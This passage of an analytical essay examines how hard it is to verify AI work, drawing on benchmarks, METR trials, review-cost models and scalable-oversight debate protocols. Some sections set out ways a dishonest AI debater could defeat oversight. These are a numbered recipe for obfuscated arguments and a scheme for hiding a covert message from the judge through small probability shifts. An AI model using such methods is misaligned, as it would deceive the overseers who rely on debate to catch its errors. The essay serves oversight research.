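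Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples is very weak evidence, because people mostly wouldn't notice the cases where a flaw is hard to recognize even after someone points it out. He also cited jury trials, where lawyers point out holes in each other's arguments and juries still often get the answer wrong. Christiano answered that he had looked at some entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and that laypeople could recognize the attacks fairly quickly once someone showed them where to look. He added that researchers don't need flaws that are impossible to recognize. They can look for ones that take an hour, 10 hours or 100 hours to confirm, and they can do so in fields with ground truth, such as security, where someone who finds a hole can prove it by breaking into the system. I find this the most useful part of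 the exchange, because it gives researchers something to measure instead of competing intuitions.

Wentworth's argument about AI needs only one property that is both essential and hard to check. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceiving people, whether it is building another AI, and whether it understands "human" and "dead" the way people do. He expects the hard-to-check properties to become the bottleneck because people can outsource the easy ones. A commenter replied that developers could detect many kinds of deception, use the simpler kinds to study the subtler ones, and stop training if they found too much. That would lower the risk, but the commenter thought the chance of catching everything was pretty low. An evaluator who must rule out all serious flaws has to do the hardest check, even if the others are easy.

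### Training favors work that is easy to check

Wei's essay offers a different reason for optimism, which is that AI will become superhuman mainly at work that is cheap to check. He proposes a "verifier's law", according to which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Five properties make a task verifiable:

- people agree on which solutions are good
- checking a solution takes seconds
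- many checks can run at once
- the result of a check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- the check can rank solutions, as well as passing or failing them

The law holds because each check gives the policy a signal to learn from during training, so faster checks mean faster learning. One machine can run a two-second check 43,200 times a day, while a reviewer who needs three hours per output gets through fewer than three in a working day.

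Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best ones. One problem was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Finding a good arrangement is difficult, but a program can score any arrangement by checking that nothing overlaps and measuring the outer hexagon. Other tasks are much slower to check. Following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one, and finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy would take years.

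People can also make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to check an answer to a competition math problem, and good tests do much the same for a short program. If the tests take 40 hours to write and the model then produces 1,000 programs, writing them adds only 2.4 minutes per program, though the tests check only the behavior they exercise.

Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others. If so, AI could become far more capable than its evaluators while checking stayed easy, because the gap would be widest on tasks that are easy to check. Wentworth's hard-to-check tasks would still exist, but an AI no better at them than its evaluators would not add a new problem.

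The evidence for this partly reflects which tasks researchers have tested. Wei notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that virtually all the popular ones from the past ten years have the first four properties. But benchmarks without those properties rarely become popular, so researchers know less about how AI performs on the work that is hardest to check.

Training also removes only the flaws that the checks catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 9% of a policy's outputs have a flaw that takes half an hour on average to find, and another 1% have one that takes 20 hours. Bringing the missed-flaw rate down to 1% takes about 2.2 hours of checking per output. If training then eliminates the easy flaws, only 1% of outputs are flawed, and the policy meets that standard with no checking. At a standard of 0.1%, though, the evaluator needs about 46 hours per output both before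 and after the training, because nearly all of that time is spent looking for the hard flaws.

The selection argument also fails if abilities carry over from checkable work to other work, and AI companies are trying to make that happen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this aim in an interview quoted in a comment on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*. Reinforcement learning began with simple tasks such as math competitions, moved on to code and is now spreading to many others. Amodei says the goal is for the model to generalize beyond the skills it is taught directly, as earlier models did when trained on text from across the internet. He recalls giving one of those models a list of house sizes and prices, and it could continue the pattern though it had never seen that exact problem.

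If this works, a model could learn to plan and reason on tasks that are quick to check, then use those abilities on business strategy or scientific judgment, where it may take years to find out what was right. METR's recent results suggest that models are already improving at tasks that are hard to score. Developers could finish by training the model on such tasks with human ratings, much as they turn a model trained on internet text into a chatbot. The raters would have to judge the kind of work that Wei expected AI to be slowest to master.

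## How checking time grows with the length, novelty and accuracy of the work

Checking time depends mostly on the search time κ, which few researchers have measured directly. Researchers have more often measured how long experts spend reviewing AI work, whether people finish sooner with AI, and how the amount reviewers check changes with the number of mistakes they expect. All of these measurements provide evidence about κ, though some can be misleading.

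### Review time in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. Lijo reports that on the 220 publicly released tasks, an expert takes 404 minutes to do a task by hand and a grader takes 109 minutes to judge an output. The grading time is a proxy for how long a user would need to review the output.

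These two numbers limit how much time AI can save anyone who reviews every output. Even if the AI produced perfect drafts instantly, reviewing each one would take 109 minutes, so the work could be at most 404/109 = 3.7 times faster. GPT-5, the OpenAI model in Lijo's calculation, needed about 4.5 minutes per draft, and graders preferred its drafts to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% by hand, a task takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes on average, which is 1.12 times faster than working alone. Asking for new drafts until one is good enough takes 291 minutes on average, which is 1.39 times faster. OpenAI advertised "roughly 100x faster" in its announcement, a figure that counts only the model's time.

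Better drafts can move the speedup from 1.12 towards 3.7, but only quicker review can raise the ceiling itself.

GDPval's average review time, 109 minutes, was 27% of its average task time. This single ratio doesn't show how checking time grows with the length of the work. Checking time could grow in proportion to task length, but the averages fit other patterns just as well. GDPval's workflow also assumes that reviewers catch every flaw. Nobody knows how many the graders missed, so we don't know how accurate a 109-minute review is.

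### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on 246 issues (requests for bug fixes or new features), and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet they believed it had saved them time, misjudging its effect by about 40 percentage points.

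The size of the slowdown depends on how one averages. When Lijo reanalyzed METR's data, the typical issue took 19% longer with AI, but total hours rose by 24%. Developers did each issue only once, with or without AI, so based on this data, the share of issues where AI helped could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

A developer's total time includes writing prompts, waiting, reading code and fixing it, so the 19% doesn't measure checking time. The trial's closest proxy for missed flaws is the time developers spent fixing their code after review. On the 230 issues with a record of this, they spent 14.9 minutes per issue with AI and 9.7 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

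Lijo tested whether AI's effect on working time in the trial changed with the developer's forecast of how long the issue would take. The estimate was 0.06, where zero means that AI changes the time for short and long issues by the same proportion. The plausible range ran from −0.11 to 0.23. At the top of that range, the ratio of time with AI to time without it would grow by 17% each time the issue doubled in length, and would be 61% higher after three doublings. At the bottom, it would be 20% lower after three doublings. The trial is therefore compatible with a ratio that rises steeply or falls slowly as issues get longer. The issues were also short, with forecasts averaging under two hours, while the dispute is mostly about work that takes days.

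METR repeated the study in late 2025 and published the follow-up in 2026. This time AI reduced the time that returning developers took by 18%, or by 25% in total hours. But only nine developers returned, and METR warned that selection may have made the developers and issues in the data unrepresentative. The reversal is a reason not to assume that the original slowdown applies to newer tools, though it doesn't show which part of the work became faster.

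### When it makes sense to stop checking

The time people spend checking can also differ from the time that good checking would take. Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* shows how large the difference can be. Lijo asks how long an evaluator should check if their only aim is to waste the least time, including time lost later to missed flaws.

Suppose a flaw that gets through costs c minutes to deal with afterwards, and a flaw that the evaluator finds costs R minutes to repair. With q as the chance of a flaw and V as the checking time, as before, the expected total is

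V + q · R · (1 − exp(−V/κ)) + q · c · exp(−V/κ).

The first term is the checking, the second is repairs, and the third is the damage from missed flaws. One more minute of checking finds a flaw with a probability of about the current missed-flaw rate divided by κ, and each flaw found saves c − R minutes. The extra minute is therefore worthwhile until

missed-flaw rate = κ / (c − R).

Substituting this value of ε into V = κ · ln(q/ε) gives the checking time. The evaluator's tolerance for flaws now rises in proportion to κ, so it makes sense to let more flaws through when they are harder to find.

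Suppose 10% of outputs have a flaw, a missed flaw loses 600 minutes, and a repair takes 10. If κ is 5 minutes, the evaluator stops when the missed-flaw rate reaches 5/590, or 0.85%, which takes about 12 minutes. If κ is 50 minutes, so that flaws are ten times harder to find, the evaluator stops at 50/590, or 8.5%, after only about 8 minutes.

| Search time κ | Checking time the evaluator chooses | Outputs that still have a flaw | Checking time that would keep flaws at 0.85% |
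|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 minutes | 0.85% | 12 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 18 minutes | 1.7% | 25 minutes |
| 22 minutes | 22 minutes | 3.7% | 54 minutes |
| 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 8.5% | 123 minutes |
| 60 minutes | none | 10% | 148 minutes |

The chosen checking time rises at first, peaks at about 22 minutes and then falls to zero, even though the last column shows that good checking gets harder throughout. A company that recorded only review times might see them drop from 22 minutes to 8 and wrongly conclude that AI work had become easier to check. Review times therefore can't show that checking is getting easier unless someone also audits what the reviewers missed.

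Checking time and the missed-flaw rate also depend on how much damage a missed flaw does. If a missed flaw caused 6,000 minutes of damage instead of 600, the evaluator with a κ of 50 would check for about 124 minutes and miss only 0.83%. So the missed-flaw rate holds steady if the damage from a flaw grows as fast as the time needed to find it. That may happen with longer work, since a mistake in a large system can do more harm than one in a short script. However, the evaluator often doesn't bear the damage. With a κ of 5, an evaluator who bears only 100 of the 600 minutes would check for about three minutes and miss 5.6%.

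### Better AI, same share of flaws

In the same model, a more accurate policy doesn't reduce the share of drafts with missed flaws until it is accurate enough that checking stops. With a κ of 5 minutes, the evaluator misses flaws in 0.85% of drafts, whether 10% or 2% of the drafts have flaws. The lower flaw rate only shortens checking, from 12 minutes to about 4. If fewer than 0.85% of drafts have flaws, the evaluator doesn't check at all, and every flaw gets through.

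This assumes that the evaluator knows how often the policy makes mistakes. Someone who believes the error rate is 1% when it is 10% would check for about 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes and miss 8.5%. Lijo calculates that this evaluator saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra missed flaws are included. An evaluator who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes.

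A study of management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues fits this pattern. The researchers gave some of the consultants GPT-4 for a task chosen because the model handled it badly. According to Lijo, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and some advice on using it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. They may have trusted the model too much. They may also have judged that a wrong answer in an experiment would matter little to them, in which case stopping early was sensible. The data are consistent with both explanations.

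Lijo ran an experiment to separate them, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. Each brief it received contained nine figures from three companies' quarterly filings. The reviewer could look up one line of one company's statement at a time, and was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, so it would save time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error. Lijo planted wrong figures in a known share of the briefs and told the reviewer how common they were.

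The reviewer mostly followed the arithmetic. At a 2% error rate it looked up nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and at 10% and above it always checked every figure. Lijo then told it that 3% of briefs had errors when the true share was 30%. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. When it knew the true rate, none got through. Warning it to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews it called the number unverified and then checked nothing.

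This is good evidence that a reviewer's beliefs about accuracy can determine how much it checks, and that the resulting review can be both faster and worse. But the experiment tested one model following costs given in its instructions, and nine lookups were enough to find every planted error. A reviewer of a long research report has no such complete list of places to look, so the experiment provides little evidence about how κ grows.

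### Flaws that rarely appear

The formula also holds κ constant, but research on human attention suggests that it changes with how common flaws are. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images, similar to luggage scans, for particular objects. People missed about 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

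If the same pattern applies to AI outputs, better accuracy saves less checking than the formula implies. If one output in a hundred is flawed, a 7% miss rate leaves 0.07% of outputs with an undetected flaw, while a 30% miss rate leaves 0.3%, about four times as many. Reviewers would have to search more to get back to 0.07%, just when they feel that searching is least necessary.

Lijo's optimal evaluator also misses a larger share of flaws when they are rare, but it does so deliberately, to save time. With a κ of 5 minutes and the same stakes as before, it lets through 8.5% of flaws when 10% of outputs have one, and 85% when only 1% do. People searching images may instead stop noticing rare targets, in which case a higher penalty for mistakes might not help much. An evaluator who has become used to good work could have both problems.

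The evidence for the attention effect comes from images, so it may not apply to reading a contract or a code change. Lijo's AI experiment couldn't test the effect, because at low error rates the briefs contained almost no planted errors. Lijo then looked for errors the drafting model had made on its own, but there were none in 140 briefs.

### Does novel work take longer to check?

Length and accuracy leave out novelty, which is central to the argument that checking becomes expensive. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats a task as a series of E decisions. A fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) of them are novel, meaning that the AI can't reliably guess what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, check the output, correct mistakes and divide up the work. Total human effort is

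H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) · E,

where c_v, c_c and c_d are the effort per decision of checking, correcting and dividing up. A task with twice as many decisions takes twice as much human effort. A better AI lowers the multipliers but never changes the straight line, unless it can do everything itself, in which case human effort drops to a fixed amount.

Liang acknowledges that this follows directly from the assumptions, since each part is proportional to E to begin with. Simulations with 10 to 5,000 decisions produced straight lines too, as they had to. They are more useful for showing where the effort goes. Specifying one novel decision costs one unit, correcting one error costs two, and the AI gets 95% of routine decisions right but only 30% of novel ones. Working through these settings gives the effort per decision:

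| Share of decisions that are novel | Specifying | Checking | Correcting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.99 |

Human effort rises fivefold from the first row to the last, but checking stays at 0.05. Novelty makes the AI wrong more often, which raises q in the search formula, and it makes people explain more. But in this model it doesn't make errors harder to find, so κ stays the same. Checking time grows only with the logarithm of q, so novelty increases it much less than pessimists expect. Their argument requires that novel work raise κ, which the model neither supports nor contradicts.

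Liang's second argument for why long tasks need proportionally more supervision is that small errors add up. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. A person who wants each stretch of work between checks to have an 80% chance of being right has to check every 22 steps, or about 45 times in a task of 1,000 steps. Liang concludes that improvements in reliability only slowly reduce how often people have to check.

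At 99.9% reliability, however, the person can check every 223 steps, so the same task needs only four or five checks. If the AI makes ten times fewer errors per step each time the tasks get ten times longer, the number of checks per task stays about the same, but each check covers more work. Total checking time then depends on how long it takes to judge 223 steps instead of 22, which again depends on κ.

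Liang considers the predictions consistent with coding benchmarks, data on scientific productivity and reports from practitioners, but the numbers above are only a weak test of them. METR's developer trial found no clear relationship between an issue's length and AI's effect, which is what linear growth predicts, but its range of uncertainty also included steeper growth. GDPval offers a single ratio. Neither study measured the novelty of the work. Linear growth is a reasonable default for tasks like these, but this evidence doesn't justify extending it to much longer or more novel work.

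Liang's more testable prediction is that AI will advance fastest on work that is easy to check, as Wei also expects, while strategy, design and writing will remain hard to automate however capable AI becomes.

### Longer tasks and weaker measurements

In METR's capability update of November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour for the best models in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

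Results on tasks that require judgment were weaker. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes MIT Technology Review's account of them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Liang was right that judgment lags behind, but the claim that it resists improvement looks doubtful.

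If reviewers always need 27% of the time the work would take by hand, as in GDPval, then at these horizons a one-hour task would take 16 minutes to review and a 27-hour task more than 7 hours. METR's own tasks don't need this much review because they have checkable answers. The estimate applies to work of the same length without an answer key, such as a plan for a research project, and it assumes that the GDPval ratio holds for work four times as long as GDPval's average.

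How soon people will face that much review is uncertain, because models do worse on ordinary work than on tests. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference by comparing the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. For the same models, estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those from Google's. For the strongest models on September 1, 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while the comparable company figures work out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

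Some of that gap probably comes from the method. Naam converts scores on a general capability index into horizons, and the conversion may not hold for every model. Some real assignments may also be impossible for anyone to complete, which would lower a measure based on 80% success. Even so, a difference this large suggests that the 27-hour horizon is a poor guide to how much uncheckable work people can hand over today.

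The horizon estimates are also getting less precise as they grow. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, so there are few tasks that the best models fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR also has to guess more often how long a person would take on the longer tasks.

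Those guesses can change the time horizons considerably. ErnestScribbler found that the horizons rise by 28–47% if the calculation accounts for people's failed attempts, and that a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* shows that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A curve of checking time against time horizon could therefore bend even if nothing about the checking had changed.

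Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects that trends will remain hard to establish for work that is hard to verify. On judgment tasks such as test design, someone has to read each design and decide whether it is good. METR's researchers can do this while the designs are mediocre. If a model's designs became better than their own, they would need longer to tell a subtle improvement from a subtle mistake, and measuring the model would take as much effort as supervising it.

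## Whether a long argument can be checked in separate parts

How much time evaluators save through decomposition, or checking a long piece of work claim by claim, depends on how the claims fit together.

Suppose two bookkeepers add up the same 1,000 invoices and get different totals. An evaluator asks both for their subtotal after invoice 500. If the subtotals differ, there is a mistake in the first half. If they match, there is one in the second. The evaluator then splits the faulty half in the same way. After ten rounds, the bookkeepers disagree about a single addition, which takes seconds to check. Finding a disputed addition among 8,000 invoices would take only 13 rounds.

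A long sum can be checked in halves because the subtotal contains everything from the first half that matters to the second. A contract with 1,000 clauses has no equivalent of a subtotal, because any clause can conflict with any other. Clause 40 might give a customer 30 days to cancel while clause 700 gives 14, and each looks fine alone. There are 499,500 pairs of clauses (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2), and comparing them all at ten seconds a pair would take about 1,390 hours. Finding a flaw that shows only when three clauses are read together could mean checking about 166 million combinations.

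A lawyer checking a contract for conflicts would skip most pairs of clauses, since a cancellation clause has little to do with one about parking. Skipping safely requires knowing which clauses affect each other, which is harder in unfamiliar work. However, the evaluator can confirm a conflict in ten seconds once someone points it out, so someone else could do the searching.

### Making an opponent do the search

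*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems to do this search. Two AIs answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One AI's win is the other's loss, so training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, a person asks where to go on vacation. One AI suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The person doesn't have to hear every argument about beaches and weather, because each statement answers the one before it. The possible arguments form a tree, and the debate follows one branch. This gives the right answer only if, as the proposal assumes, "it is harder to lie than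 to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat that assumption as something to test.

"AI Safety via Debate" proves that if both AIs have unlimited computing power and argue perfectly, a judge with little computing power can settle every question that Shamir's interactive proofs cover. For example, to settle who can force a win from a position in Hex, the AIs play the game out and the judge checks who won. To count the primes below a billion, one AI states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. Its opponent says which half's count is wrong, and they repeat the process in that half. After 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

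Debate also has an advantage over interactive proofs when some steps of an argument depend on a black box, such as a person's judgment. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main theorems about interactive proofs become false in that case. Debate avoids this problem by making two AIs compete.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how much the judge of a debate has to read. One AI writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the other names a step that it says is wrong. The judge reads the location of that step, its result and its two inputs. For 1,000 steps, that comes to 13 bits (ten for the location and three for the values), and for 8,000 steps it comes to 16. Each doubling in length adds one bit, so by this measure the judge's work hardly grows. But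 the paper's theorem assumes all-powerful debaters, and whether debates between real language models scale this way is still an open question.

People may also struggle to follow the steps. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One AI says that a particular lemma is the first mistake. It has to name the first mistake because otherwise it could move to a new objection whenever one failed. The dispute then narrows to a single inference. The judge may not know what a "free functor" or a "left adjoint" is, but can still see whether the conclusion follows from the statements both sides accept. Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, since a statement could look logical and still hide a flaw.

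Conclusions that depend on several lines of evidence are also a concern. One AI could summarize the evidence, and a second AI could challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when each piece of evidence counts independently, but it's unclear whether it works when the pieces interact.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes debates in which people played the debaters and the judge. Some dishonest tactics exploited the separation between parts. In one, a debater made an ambiguous statement early on, then later claimed that it meant whatever suited the point under discussion. The researchers countered this by saving a copy of the debater at the time of the statement and letting the opponent question the copy, which didn't know how the debate had continued. In another, a debater made claims that were each true but misleading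 together. The researchers then added a question about whether the claims really supported the answer, which the debaters could dispute like any other.

They found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build one as follows:

1. Start with the answer to defend, which may be false.
2. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
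3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer.
4. Repeat many times.

If the answer is wrong, some of the subclaims are probably false, but neither debater knows which, even if the honest debater has good independent reasons to reject the answer.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of those claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which one, round after round, could factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently. They think a judge would see through this case. They were more concerned about the physics questions in their trials, because they could build obfuscated arguments for all of them, and the only easy way to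 find the flaw was to read every claim.

Halving the argument saves no time when nobody knows where the false claim is. If one claim in 1,000 is false, the opponent has to guess at each split and reaches the false claim in about one of every 1,000 debates. An evaluator who checks claims at random has to check 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. Search time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the argument.

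A judge who rejected every long argument would reject many correct ones. Almost every step of an obfuscated argument is true, so checking some of the steps probably won't distinguish it from a correct one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can only establish arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to be right unless many steps are wrong. They think many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither. An expert can be justifiably confident in a conclusion because of experience and intuition, while an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step might be enormously long.

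### Writing out every step

In doubly-efficient debate, proposed in a 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, one AI writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge, so that no step is hidden. The other AI reads everything and points to a step it considers wrong. People judge only that step, so the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The honest side needs a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

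The protocol assumes that a complete argument exists that people could check by reading all of it, and that the AIs can predict human judgments accurately. Because people disagree, the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It leaves out one study as flawed and estimates that three-quarters of raters would agree. If the opponent objects, raters examine that study, and the AI wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

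How close the AI's estimate must be to the raters' share depends on K, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to individual judgments. If K is 1, changing the probability of every judgment by up to one percentage point moves the probability of the conclusion by at most one point. Even then, the published protocol requires the AI's estimate to be within 1/600 of the raters' share. Settling one dispute takes about 20 million human answers, though this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The proof uses generous constants, but even an ordinary opinion poll would need about 350,000 raters for that precision.

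The number of answers also rises with the square of K. If K grows in proportion to the length of the argument, an argument eight times as long needs 64 times as many answers, and reading all of it would take less effort. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that their protocol saves effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the length.

### Conclusions that survive a few errors

Checking is much easier when a conclusion can be right even if some of the claims behind it are false. Suppose a conclusion that rests on 1,000 claims is wrong only if at least a tenth of them are false. If it is wrong, an evaluator who checks 29 claims at random has a 95% chance of finding a false one. Checking 29 claims gives about the same chance if the conclusion rests on 8,000.

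| Way of checking | Checks for 1,000 claims | Checks for 8,000 claims | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, when someone knows where the flaw is | 10 | 13 | 1.3 times |
| Random checks, when the conclusion is wrong only if a tenth of the claims are false | 29 | 29 | None |
| Reading every claim | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 times |
| Comparing every pair of claims | 499,500 | 31,996,000 | 64 times |

Only the last row outgrows the length of the work in the strict sense.

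Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on having two equally able AIs, one of them truthful. They propose a protocol that needs only one AI. The AI proves that it combined the human judgments correctly, and the evaluator checks a random sample of those judgments. The sample size is roughly 1 divided by the share of judgments that can be wrong without changing the conclusion. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that some tasks allow no such shortcut. If the result depends on every answer being right, an evaluator with only one AI has to check every answer.

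Chen and colleagues suggest making fragile conclusions more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This should remove careless errors, but it won't help with a mistake that most people share.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the best-developed answer to obfuscated arguments, also relies partly on robustness. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true, without having to find a false one. The prover picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and earns a reward that depends on the size of the estimate's error. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a person judges the last subclaim. The main theorem in an early version contained an error, which a July 2026 revision corrects.

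Suppose the prover's argument needs ten subclaims to be true, one is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the overall claim almost no chance. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, but the estimate for it was only ten points too low, so the prover gains little. If the prover makes the same kind of argument for that subclaim, the next estimate will be off by only about one point, so it gains less and less by hiding a flaw.

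An honest prover can still lose if its argument is too sensitive to small doubts, so the protocol requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable (rho-stable) if changing the probability of each subclaim by up to one percentage point changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ points. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the argument concludes that most studies support it. Overturning that conclusion would take errors in a quarter of the favorable studies, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, one point of doubt about each can add up to ten points of doubt about the conclusion, so ρ is 10.

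The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. If each round splits a claim into ten parts, three rounds cover 1,000 claims. Training then needs on the order of 64 debates if ρ is 4, and about 1,000 if ρ is 10, which is no better than picking claims at random. The estimator's computation also grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so the prover can only split a claim into a few parts at a time.

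When an argument isn't stable, the estimator can win even if the argument is correct. The protocol fails to establish some true conclusions, but it still doesn't reward false ones. Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to a proof checker such as Lean and using debate for less precise claims. Their guarantees hold on average over many questions, not for each verdict.

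### Small shifts across many steps

Allowing a margin of error at each step also gives a debater room to pursue a second aim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater that gives the right answer but has another aim, such as conveying something to the judge about an unrelated question. In doubly-efficient debate, this debater can shift many of its probability estimates slightly in one direction. Each shift is within the margin, so the opponent can't win by challenging any one of them. The information the shifts carry grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Halving their size cuts the information per round to a quarter, but a debate four times as long carries the same total.

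The problem resembles the conflicting contract clauses, since nobody can see it by looking at one step. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also compare estimates across a sliding window of recent rounds. This narrows the range of shifts that go unpunished but gives the judge more work. Their analysis is mathematical and doesn't show whether real language models would make such shifts.

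### Experiments with isolated pieces

Theory can't show how well people judge a claim without its context. Some researchers studied this before today's language models existed, under the name factored cognition. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes factored cognition as a person splitting a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. The research organization Ought wanted to know whether groups could do complex work if each member saw very little of it.

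In an experiment on short arguments about movie reviews, Ought (2020) showed each participant only one step. Participants who judged just the main claim did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Checking one or two levels of supporting claims separately gave better-than-chance results and exposed some of the invalid arguments. People can therefore find some flaws without seeing the whole argument. But doing better than chance doesn't make the method reliable, and the arguments were much shorter than a research report or a large program.

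Barnes and Christiano's physics debates were harder. One honest argument had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. So small errors by the judge could decide the debate even when the honest side had made no mistakes.

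Irving and colleagues ran a simpler experiment with software. Two programs argued about which digit was in a handwritten image, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels. With random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When the programs chose the pixels, the honest one won 74.4% of the time. That rose to 88.9% when the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, because all its evidence then had to fit that digit.

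### Rebuilding the author's reasoning

Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, argue that reviewers can't simply inspect the pieces. They say that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it. The writer comes to understand the script by writing it, while the reviewer has to work out what it is meant to do, trace each step against that, and decide which differences matter. Feng and Liu expect the effort of reviewing to depend on the depth of the reasoning as well as its length, because errors compound when a reviewer skips a level.

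Feng and Liu don't measure any of this. GDPval's graders worked much faster than the experts who did the tasks, but may not have fully understood the work.

If Feng and Liu are right, dividing the work among reviewers can increase the total effort. As an invented example, suppose an argument has 1,000 claims that each take a minute to check, and a reviewer needs three hours to understand the overall reasoning. One reviewer finishes in about 20 hours. Ten reviewers with 100 claims each finish in under five hours but spend about 47 hours in total, because each has to understand the overall reasoning.

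Debate could avoid much of that. The prover-estimator paper gives the example of an AI that submits a large code change. An opposing AI claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the dispute narrows to whether a library behaves as documented, then to which version of the library is installed. A human judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the change. Debate saves the most effort when a fault comes down to one checkable fact. If the program does what its author intended but the intention was wrong, the judge may still have to understand the whole design.

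## What machine checking settles and what it leaves to people

A person has to judge the last step of even a successful debate, whereas a computer checks every step of a formal proof. In 2026, AI systems began writing formal proofs of theorems that mathematicians had worked on for centuries. People still have to decide whether the theorem the computer checked is the one they meant, and researchers disagree about how much work that takes.

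### How Lean checks a proof

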